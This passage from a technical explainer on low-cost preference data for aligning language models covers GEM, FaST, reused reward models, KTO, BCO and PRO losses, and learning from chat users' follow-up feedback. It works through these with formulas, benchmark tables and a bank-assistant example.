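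score = λ × (average uncertainty at the least certain steps) − (uncertainty about the final answer).

An answer scores high if it explores several directions and then reaches a confident conclusion. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

GEM reached 75.4% on RewardBench, compared with 63.2% for DPO on the same pairs. On a medical test set, it agreed with the reference labels 78.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for DPO. With 500 pairs, it scored 63.0% on general preferences, 4.5 points more than the next-best method. Again the baselines look weak, since the DPO model did slightly worse on RewardBench than untrained Llama did in the GFRIEND tests. The medical labels came from "experts or heuristic signals", so agreement with them isn't necessarily agreement with doctors. The scoring formula also contains no human judgement, so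 if a model is confident in a wrong answer about a bank's fees, that answer would get a good score.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model to one person, and needs far fewer labels because it learns only one weight for each of 20 features from them. The user answers a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, picking a favourite from three or four answers to each. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, without the user's choices, and proposes the 20 features on which the answers differ, such as how humorous they are. A small language model rates every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. The weighted sum of these ratings serves as the user's personal reward model, which then ranks new answers from the model being adapted for use in further training.

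With 64 training questions from a fantasy role-playing game, this reward model picked the user's favourite among three answers 69.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for a conventional reward model. With 50 everyday questions and four answers each, the figures were 75.3% and 72.0%. The conventional model got at least 96% right on its own training questions, a clear sign that it had memorised them. In the tests of generated answers, plain DPO without a reward model was close behind FaST, and on the everyday questions it beat the unadapted model more often than any other trained model did.

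Thonet and colleagues built both datasets, using GPT-4o to simulate all 18 users. The profiles for the everyday questions combined only three traits (level of expertise, amount of detail and tone), which are easy to capture with 20 features. Real customers may have tastes that no feature covers. Still, the approach could suit an organisation as well as a person. The bank could write down 20 qualities it cares about and learn their weights from a few hundred comparisons.

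### Reusing a public reward model

A team can use a public reward model, trained on other people's comparisons, to score its own model's answers in RLHF without buying any labels. The reward model has to work on those answers even though its training data may not include any from the team's model or cover the same subjects.

For general chat, preference data can still be useful when the model changes, as Llama 3.3's gains from the HelpSteer3 reward model showed. Moving to a new subject looks riskier. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Prometheus 2 fell from 72% on RewardBench to 63% on the medical questions, and GenRM from 75% to 65%. GPT-4o scored about 80% on both, so the medical set wasn't simply harder.

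Pukdee and colleagues used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 in place of human raters. It labeled both the training and test data, so their results don't show that its scores match people's preferences. The experiment does suggest a way to adapt such a model with little compute. They froze an 8-billion-parameter language model and trained only a linear layer on top. A team could do the same with a public reward model and its own few thousand pairs, and would have far fewer weights to fit than in full fine-tuning.

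Before relying on a public reward model, the bank should have its staff compare about 200 pairs of answers from its assistant. If the reward model agrees with the staff on 75% of the pairs, the true agreement rate is probably between 69% and 81%. The bank should also look at the disagreements by task, since a good average could hide poor judgement on mortgages.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

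A team can also label every comparison but use people for only some of them. According to Lambert, 2025 work by Miranda and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues found that the best mix sends hard examples to humans and most of the rest to AI. Earlier studies had claimed that AI feedback could replace human labels entirely, especially for chat, but the later work also tested other abilities, including reasoning. Lambert adds that nobody has worked out the right balance for all domains.

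Every pair gets a label here, unlike in active selection, which leaves the unselected pairs unlabeled. So the finding that random selection is hard to beat isn't evidence against this approach.

Sending only the hardest tenth of the bank's 80,000 comparisons to people would cut the cost of human labels to between $8,000 and $80,000, and AI labels for the other 72,000 would add less than $720. To find the hardest comparisons, the bank could look for pairs that a reward model scores nearly equally or that two judge models rank differently.

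Both tests miss the cases where the models are confident and wrong. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not a shared bias. If every AI judge rates a friendly answer higher even though it quotes an outdated fee, the judges won't disagree, so no person will see the pair. The bank should therefore spend some of its human labels on a random sample of the easy pairs. If AI labels were wrong on 5% of them, 800 checks would find about 40 errors, enough to notice if most came from one task. The bank could then send that whole task to people.

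The hard pairs will also cost more than average to label, because they take longer to read and more often need an expert. If all 8,000 needed the specialist from the earlier estimate, at $20 per pair, the human share would cost $160,000, twice the top of the range above.

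## Training on single good-or-bad ratings

All the methods so far need a person or a model to compare two answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a good-or-bad rating of each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from one of the bank's customers.

How much a single rating saves over a comparison depends on who gives it. A paid rater who marks one answer still has to read the conversation that led to it. At the average lengths in HelpSteer3-Preference, she would read about 4,300 characters instead of the 6,000 needed to compare two answers, only 28% less. A customer who has already read the answer rates it for free, but such ratings can mislead in ways the next section covers.

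### From prospect theory to a loss

KTO starts from prospect theory, the account that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point z₀. Each further gain matters less to them, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated this value function for the median person:

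v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses.

A gain of $100 is worth 57.5 on this scale, a gain of $200 is worth 106 (less than twice as much), and a loss of $100 is worth −129.

A language model needs something in place of the money. KTO uses the implied reward,

r(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

which is the log-ratio from the DPO loss.

With only one answer, the β · log Z(x) term from the derivation of DPO doesn't cancel. KTO leaves the term out because it only needs to determine whether an answer's implied reward is above or below a reference point, not recover the hidden scores of the Bradley-Terry model. For an optimal policy, β times the implied reward differs from the true reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the implied reward still ranks answers to the same prompt correctly.

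KTO sets the reference point z₀ to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implied reward of the answers the policy would write. The idea is that people judge an answer against everything else the model might have written. DPO fits the same framework, except that its reference point is a single rejected answer.

Computing z₀ exactly would mean generating many new answers, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of rated answers and shifts them by one place, so that each prompt is next to another prompt's answer. The bank's question about a blocked card might end up with an answer about mortgage rates. KTO estimates z₀ as the average log-ratio of these mismatched combinations, or zero if the average is negative. If four of them have log-ratios of 0.9, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correct combinations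 because the answers in a dataset are often chosen as clear examples of good or bad, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. They accept a biased estimate in exchange for less random variation. If a team has already run SFT on the same good answers, the estimate soon approaches zero, and the team can fix z₀ at zero to save computing.

The last change is to the shape of the value function. The exponent makes training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces the power function with the logistic function σ, which also flattens out for large gains and large losses:

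- for a good answer, v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) and the loss is λ_D − v
- for a bad answer, v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) and the loss is λ_U − v

Training lowers the average loss over all rated answers. The weights λ_D and λ_U ("desirable" and "undesirable") replace the 2.25. The number β controls how quickly the value flattens, and in practice it limits the policy's drift much as it does in DPO.

Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, the implied reward is 2 and z₀ is 0.5. Then β(r − z₀) is 0.15, and σ(0.15) is 0.54. If the customer marked the answer good, the loss is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. If she marked it bad, the loss is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. Before training, the loss would have been 0.5 in both cases.

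Now suppose the policy raises the implied reward of the good answer from 2 to 3, but unrelated answers also become more likely and z₀ rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The loss is still 0.46. To lower it, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answer from other text.

The size of each update is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r − z₀). This is 0.25 when u is 0 and only 0.045 when u is 3 or −3. KTO therefore learns little from a good answer that the policy has made much less likely than the reference model does. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly. KTO's small updates protect the model when a customer clicks the wrong rating, but they also mean that KTO may never learn a correctly rated answer that is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

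### Settings and unequal numbers of ratings

Users seldom give equal numbers of good and bad ratings, and the two weights can correct for this. With n_D good and n_U bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) between 1 and 1.5.

For 1,000 good and 10,000 bad answers, the team would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. For 10,000 good and 1,000 bad answers, it could leave λ_D at 1 and set λ_U between 6.7 and 10.

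The recommended range is a rule of thumb from experiments. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on unbalanced samples from three datasets, and 1:1 worked best on a fourth, UltraFeedback. The researchers suspect that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they suggest trying a ratio below 1. A bank that worries about misquoted fees might do the same, but it should test the choice because changing λ_D can lower scores. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, lowering λ_D from 1 to 0.5 cut one model's score on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) from 52.6% to 30.5%. Raising it to 2 cut the score on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) from 53.5% to 43.0%.

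Weighting also magnifies errors in the smaller class. If λ_D is 13, one mistaken thumbs-up counts as much as 13 thumbs-down. A team needs some bad answers to benefit from KTO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on good answers alone, KTO averaged 29.6% to 31.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 29.7% for SFT on the same data.

The learning rate matters more than any other setting. The best value for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best value for DPO, and the researchers recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the AdamW optimizer, compared with DPO's usual default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. For β, they suggest 0.01 to 0.10 for larger models that have been through SFT and 0.10 to 1.00 for smaller models that haven't. For Llama-3 8B, they recommend 0.05 after SFT and 0.10 without it. Batches should contain 8 to 128 examples, and the training code must process at least two at a time to estimate z₀.

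Teams with ratings from 1 to 5 can also use KTO by choosing a threshold between good and bad. They can give more weight to the extreme ratings, which are less ambiguous than a 3.

### The 2024 experiments

An unexpected result led Ethayarajh and colleagues to develop KTO. They had trained models with a simplified version of PPO that used no reward model and instead gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. This method matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B. Good-or-bad labels therefore seemed to be enough if the loss function had the right shape.

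*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* compared KTO with DPO on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The training data combined three public preference datasets (Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP), and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the answers that SFT would have used as targets. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. On the Pythia models, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

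Further tests involved training Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant and Zephyr-β-SFT, a model derived from Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback. In one version, KTO used only one answer per prompt, so none of the original pairs remained.

| Test, in % | DPO | KTO, all answers | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 60.0 | 65.2 | 63.1 |
| Mistral: win rate, human judges | 62.1 | 72.9 | Not tested |
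| Zephyr: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr: BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| Zephyr: HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Zephyr: MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Zephyr: TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |

The one-answer version used 72% less data on OpenAssistant. Its win rate was 0.631 (90% confidence interval 0.595 to 0.667), compared with 0.600 for DPO (0.563 to 0.637). Because the intervals overlap, the result is better evidence that the two perform equally well than that the one-answer version is superior. The human evaluation is stronger evidence because its difference was significant, but it covered only 214 comparisons per method and left out questions that needed specialist knowledge. KTO has a large lead on mathematics. Its loss on TydiQA should concern a team that works in several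 languages, although the one-answer version didn't show this loss.

The comparison may have been slightly unfair to KTO because the researchers used DPO's default learning rate, a tenth of the rate they recommend for KTO, for every method.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested unbalanced data by deleting up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama-7B and raising λ_D, the weight on good answers, to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs, which is encouraging for a company that receives mostly negative feedback.

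However, most of the feedback in these experiments came from preference pairs. The researchers split each pair and assumed that the chosen answer was good and the rejected one bad, which they call a naive assumption. The experiments therefore test natural ratings only indirectly, because even with one answer per prompt, an answer counted as good if it had been preferred to another, not if a user had approved of it. The researchers also deleted good answers at random, which left the good and bad groups with similar prompts. The bank's feedback might differ by topic, with customers praising answers about cards and complaining about those on mortgages.

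### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat good-or-bad ratings as an ordinary classification problem. Their method, BCO, trains the policy so that its own implied reward predicts the rating. Let s be β times the log-ratio. The loss is

−log σ(s − δ) for a good answer and −log σ(δ − s) for a bad one,

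where δ is a threshold halfway between the average s of the good answers and the average s of the bad ones.

The BCO loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. For a chosen answer with score s_w and a rejected one with score s_l, let a = s_w − δ and b = δ − s_l. The DPO loss is −log σ(a + b), which equals log(1 + e^(−(a+b))). The two BCO losses add up to log[(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b))]. Expanding the product gives 1 + e^(−(a+b)) plus two positive terms, e^(−a) and e^(−b), so the BCO loss is always larger. Minimizing it lowers the upper bound on the DPO loss, and a good choice of δ makes the bound tighter.

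For example, if s_w is −1 and s_l is −3, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO losses add up to 1.36 when δ is zero and 0.63 when δ is −2, halfway between the scores.

Jung and colleagues make two criticisms of KTO. The first is that it makes only small updates on examples that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas BCO keeps learning from them. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) likewise credits BCO with preserving informative gradients across examples. The second criticism is that KTO never lets its reference point fall below zero. As training moves the policy away from the reference model, the average implied reward of the rated answers needs to become negative. A reference point stuck at zero holds that average up and keeps the policy too close to where it started.

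Without pairs, the connection to DPO also holds only if the good and bad answers come from similar prompts. Suppose the bank has 1,000 rated answers about cards, 80% of them good, and 1,000 about mortgages, 20% good. Most of the good answers are about cards and most of the bad ones are about mortgages, so the model could tell them apart by subject without learning what makes an answer helpful.

The 2024 version of BCO corrects for this by weighting the bad answers. A small classifier estimates the probability p of a good rating from the prompt alone, and each bad answer gets the weight p / (1 − p). For the bank, the weight is 4 for cards and 0.25 for mortgages. The 200 bad card answers therefore count as 800 and the 800 bad mortgage answers as 200, which matches the mix of cards and mortgages among the good answers.

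To test the method, Jung and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from UltraFeedback and counted only those with the top helpfulness score as good. Good and bad answers were fairly balanced on chat tasks, but most answers on question-answering tasks were bad. They trained the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM-2 and measured how often its answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The win rate was 12.2% with the plain classification loss, 13.8% with the threshold δ, 14.8% with the weighting and 16.2% with both. On similar datasets built from the answers of two Llama 2 models, KTO failed to align StableLM at all. The researchers suggest that KTO may need a stronger base model to cope with mismatched prompts.

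These gains are small and were measured on a small model. The 2025 revision of the paper leaves the prompt weighting out of the loss and keeps only the threshold. It compares the methods on four newer Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. On two paired datasets, KTO beat SFT but generally did worse than DPO, while BCO did about as well as DPO.

The revision also includes a test closer to natural feedback. It uses HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in NVIDIA's series, in which each answer has its own helpfulness score. The researchers counted a 4 as good and anything lower as bad. For DPO, they made pairs from the same scores and left out ties. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two small ones, possibly because pairing discards information. For example, DPO treats a pair scored 4 and 3 the same as a pair scored 1 and 0.

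It's hard to know how much of KTO's disadvantage comes from its design. Jung and colleagues kept most settings the same for all methods, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a much higher learning rate for KTO than for DPO. The earlier KTO experiments also contradict part of the case for BCO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues changed KTO's σ to log σ, the form that BCO uses, the GSM8K score fell by 11 points and the BIG-Bench Hard score by 9.4. They kept KTO's reference point, so BCO's threshold could explain why log σ worked better in BCO. A team with natural ratings has good reason to try both methods before choosing one.

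### KTO and DPO in later comparisons

No method performed consistently best in research from 2025 and 2026. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They tried several values of β for each method and reported the best results.

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | 18.4 | 17.4 |
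| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted (%) | 19.8 | 14.6 |
| MT-Bench, conversations scored by a judge model | 5.52 | 5.98 |
| ARC, science questions (%) | 61.8 | 55.4 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions (%) | 19.2 | 25.7 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (%) | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 32.0 | 33.0 |

DPO's big lead on the unadjusted AlpacaEval score mostly disappears when the score is adjusted for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. But KTO can lengthen answers too. It kept answer length about the same in the 2024 paper, but when Guo and colleagues used it to train Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with β at 0.1, the average answer grew from 114 to 236 tokens while the win rate fell by 6.6%. A team should track length during training and stop if answers grow without getting better.

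Guo and colleagues also tested more unbalanced data by deleting 99% of either the good or the bad answers. KTO still had a win rate of 48.3% with 1% of the bad answers left, but the rate fell to 22.6% with 1% of the good answers left, and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. So the finding that KTO can do without 90% of the good answers doesn't extend to 99%. A company that receives almost nothing but complaints should add good answers from another source, such as replies written by its support staff.

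In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested what happens when a team has preference data for one subject but needs the model for another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. In a second experiment, they trained on preference data for questions from an engineering forum and tested on questions from a cookery forum. For KTO, they split the preference pairs into single good-or-bad ratings. They used GPT-5-nano to measure how often the model's answers beat human ones. The table gives the results for the news summaries and the engineering questions.

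| Training before the preference stage | News summaries, %: DPO / KTO | Engineering questions, %: DPO / KTO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 41.0 | 60.7 / 64.2 |
| SFT on the subject with preference data | 38.3 / 51.1 | 64.0 / 61.0 |
| SFT on both subjects | 68.5 / 55.4 | 59.4 / 62.2 |
| SFT on the new subject | 56.8 / 56.4 | 59.3 / 63.2 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers for the new subject, which also supplied the preferences | 78.5 / 83.0 | 72.8 / 72.4 |

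DPO and KTO each lead in five of the ten comparisons, and the choice of SFT data often matters more than which of the two is used. On the news summaries, SFT on the larger model's answers reached 83.4% without any preference training. For a team that lacks data on its own subject, getting good example answers may help more than choosing between DPO and KTO.

In programming, automated tests can mark each answer as good or bad, which removes the doubts about human raters. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared KTO and DPO after training both on the same pool of passing and failing programs. They differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven scores. KTO has a practical advantage because DPO needs both a passing and a failing program for the same task. If every attempt at a task fails, DPO can't use any of them.

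### Losses that accept several kinds of feedback

The bank could easily have a few thousand preference pairs from paid raters, a larger number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from customers, and 1-to-5 scores from its quality team. The simplest way to combine them is to convert them all to good-or-bad ratings for KTO or BCO, but this discards the finer distinctions.

Guo and colleagues propose a single loss for pairs, thumbs and numerical ratings. Their method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), comes from splitting the DPO loss into two parts. The first part raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its score, which is how often it beats other answers minus one half for pairs, and its rating minus the average for thumbs or numerical ratings. The second part discourages the policy from changing the probabilities of different answers by very different factors.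 It doesn't use the ratings, so it can also cover answers that nobody has rated.

That second part addresses a known problem with DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so the policy can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset, which may be worse than either. PRO treats all the unrated answers as one large answer, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the rated ones. This lets PRO control how much probability moves to the unrated answers with almost no extra computation.

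In the Mistral-7B experiment, PRO with binary feedback scored 20.5% on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval and 6.06 on MT-Bench, ahead of both DPO and KTO. With only 1% of the good answers left in Anthropic-HH, PRO at first did worse than KTO, winning 5.6% of comparisons. Increasing the weight on the second part of the loss raised its win rate to 57.2%. PRO can therefore work with extremely imbalanced data, but only if the team has enough test data to tune that weight.

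Guo and colleagues tested pairs, binary feedback and numerical scores in separate training runs. Their results support using the same loss for different kinds of data, but they don't show how well it works on a mixture of them. The bank would still have to decide how much one expert comparison should count against one customer's thumbs-down.

### Choosing between KTO and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary feedback, especially when good and bad ratings are unbalanced. For preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, they expect DPO to do better, because KTO may underfit. They favour KTO if the pairs are noisy or contradictory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, gives similar advice for binary, unbalanced and noisy feedback.

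The case for KTO on contradictory pairs rests partly on a theorem. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. If DPO fits these preferences perfectly, the policy's probabilities satisfy

π(A) / π(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(A) / π_ref(B).

With p at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the first factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to write B as A, the trained model will still write B more often, even though most raters prefer A. The probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by that much. With p at 0.9, the factor is about 3.5 billion, so the problem mostly disappears when raters agree.

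When good and bad ratings are weighted equally, KTO's optimal policy always gives the answer most raters prefer. This may suit a bank whose raters disagree about which answer is correct. It is less attractive if 60% of customers like short answers and 40% like detailed ones, because the 40% would never get the answers they prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

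The later experiments support the first part of the rule better than the rest. KTO and BCO can use ratings that DPO can't, and that advantage holds whether or not they score higher on benchmarks. For pairs, the evidence is too mixed to choose a method by the apparent noise in the data alone. A team that already has pairs can split them into single ratings and train with both methods, since fine-tuning a small model costs far less than having people compare the two results.

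## Collecting feedback from users after release

KTO and BCO are attractive because users can supply ratings for free, but few do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If each of the bank's 10,000 daily conversations came from a different customer, the bank would collect 100 to 300 ratings a day and need between nine months and just over two years to reach 80,000.

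Users react far more often in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
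| The same request repeated, with nothing added | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Users sent almost one message with feedback for every opening request. The bank would receive nearly 5,000 such messages a day if half of its conversations went past the first answer and its customers behaved like these users. A released product therefore yields plenty of feedback, but mostly as complaints and corrections inside the conversation. Praise is about as rare as a click, with one such message for every 21 that ask the model to try again.

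### Thumbs, side-by-side choices and edits

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show why the user chose it. A customer may click thumbs-down because the answer is wrong, or because it correctly tells her that she owes a fee.

The customers who click also differ from those who don't. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 customers are satisfied, and that 1% of the satisfied and 5% of the dissatisfied leave a rating. The bank receives 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, so approval looks like 64% when it is 90%. Dividing each count by its response rate would correct the figure, but the bank has to survey a random sample of customers, including people who never click, to learn those rates. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied, so the bank can't survey everyone all the time. Weighting can't correct for groups of customers who never respond.

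A side-by-side choice takes more effort because the user has to read a second answer, but it gives the bank a true preference pair from its current model's answers. OpenAI lists such choices among the signals it watches when it tries out a new model on a small number of users, but it doesn't report what share of them choose. A choice can reflect the layout as well as the answers. Chang and colleagues found that people read the left answer faster than the right one and concentrated on different parts of each, so the bank should at least randomize which answer appears on which side.

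Edits take the most work and provide the most information. The edited text can serve as a demonstration, or as the chosen answer in a preference pair, with the model's draft as the rejected answer. But people only edit text they intend to use. The bank's customers have no reason to polish an answer about a blocked card, whereas support staff who send replies drafted by the assistant would edit them every day. The share of drafts they change would be easy to measure, but an unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because the employee may have approved it or may not have read it. Some edits have nothing to do with quality, such as adding the customer's name.

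### From a follow-up message to a training example

Follow-up messages need more processing because nobody has marked which ones contain feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort the feedback into praise and four negative kinds, using a scheme from earlier work. Suppose the assistant has told a customer to go to "Cards" to lift the block on foreign payments. She might rephrase her question ("I mean it fails in shops, not online"), point out a mistake ("There's no such menu"), correct it ("It's under Security"), or ask for missing information ("Do I need my PIN?"). "Thanks, that worked" is praise. Anything else, such as a question about mortgage rates, isn't feedback on the answer.

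People can apply this scheme fairly consistently. When two of the researchers separately labelled about 54 conversations, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact type. GPT-4o-mini did much worse when it had to label whole conversations. It found 36% of the messages with feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. A newer model would probably do better, but a team should label a few hundred of its own messages by hand before trusting any detector.

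How common feedback appears to be also depends on how it is defined. Liu and colleagues found feedback in the second user message of 30 out of 34 WildChat conversations, a tiny sample. Jin and colleagues found it in about 36% of the messages after the opening request, but they counted a substantially reworded request as a new request.

The next step is to decide whether the feedback applies to other users. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used Gemini 3 Flash to judge feedback from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% as relevant to every user who asks the same question. A human who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the classifications. Roughly half of the feedback a detector finds is therefore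 useful only for personalising the model, if at all.

A team can turn the remaining messages into binary labels by marking criticised answers as bad and praised answers as good, which is enough for KTO. It can also have a model rewrite a criticised answer in light of the message, then use the rewrite in the same ways as a user's edit. Jin and colleagues pair each rewrite with the original answer for DPO. Because a user's suggestion can make an answer worse, they discard any rewrite that a public reward model scores below the original.

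Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip detection and classification altogether. They show the model the original conversation again, this time with the user's next message o added as a hint, and compute how likely the model would now be to write each token of the answer. The training signal for token y_i is

log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens).

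Suppose a customer asks for a yes or no, the model writes "Yes, you can lift the block in the app", and she replies, "Just yes or no, please." If the model gave the comma after "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and gives it 0.06 when her reply is added to the context, the signal is log(0.06/0.6) = −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely there. If the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the signal is log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59. When the next message is about something else, the two probabilities barely differ, so such messages had almost no effect in the researchers' examples. The method relies on the model's ability to interpret the complaint, which makes it less suitable for weak models.

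### Does the content of the feedback help?

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected from Chatbot Arena. For each setting, they took 20,000 conversations and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers. They gave it only the user's request in one version, and added the original answer and the user's criticism in the other. They used SFT to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers.

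GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a set of longer and more complex requests from real users. Each cell in the table gives the score for training on answers written without the criticism, then the score for training on answers written with it.

| Model and conversations | MT-Bench: without / with | WildBench: without / with |
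|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

The criticism helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in every WildBench comparison. Choosing conversations in which users had complained didn't reliably help either. On WildBench, training on new answers to randomly chosen requests did slightly better than training on new answers to requests that had drawn complaints.

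The researchers also tried KTO, labelling praised answers as good and criticised ones as bad. This is closer to natural feedback than the original KTO experiments, which split up preference pairs, but the results were poor. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral improved, but far less than it did from SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers. The labels came from an unreliable detector and the answers came from other models, so these results don't show how well KTO would work with clean ratings.

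One explanation for the WildBench losses is that a user's complaint often adds details to the request. Suppose a customer asks how to send money abroad and then writes, "To Turkey, I meant." An answer about Turkey suits the two messages together but would be an odd reply to the first alone. Training the model to give that answer to the first message teaches it to guess at details the user hasn't mentioned, which does harm when a request is already complete. A reward model's scores for the LMSYS answers are consistent with this explanation. It scored the answer written with feedback higher 48% of the time when its input included the user's follow-up, but only 19% of the time when its input was the original request alone.

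Jin and colleagues got more encouraging results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, partly because they tested for something different. They held out the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users, and a judge model given a summary of the user's earlier conversations compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original. The model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the user's feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with it. On AlpacaEval, where the judge has no information about the user, the two kinds of rewrite gave similar win rates of 34.7% and 35.2%. In this experiment, at least, the content of the feedback mainly taught the model what particular users wanted.

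Kleine Buening and colleagues got mostly small gains from training on users' raw follow-ups. They used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes, then repeated the test on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
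|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions (%) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts (%) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (%) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge (%) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Several of these differences are small enough to be noise, especially in the last column. Still, the model didn't collapse when trained on unfiltered logs, and copying the logged answers worked far worse on the smaller Qwen3-4B. SFT on the WildFeedback answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, while learning from the users' follow-ups raised it to 46.1%. Many of the logged answers came from older models, and users were unhappy in more than half of the conversations.

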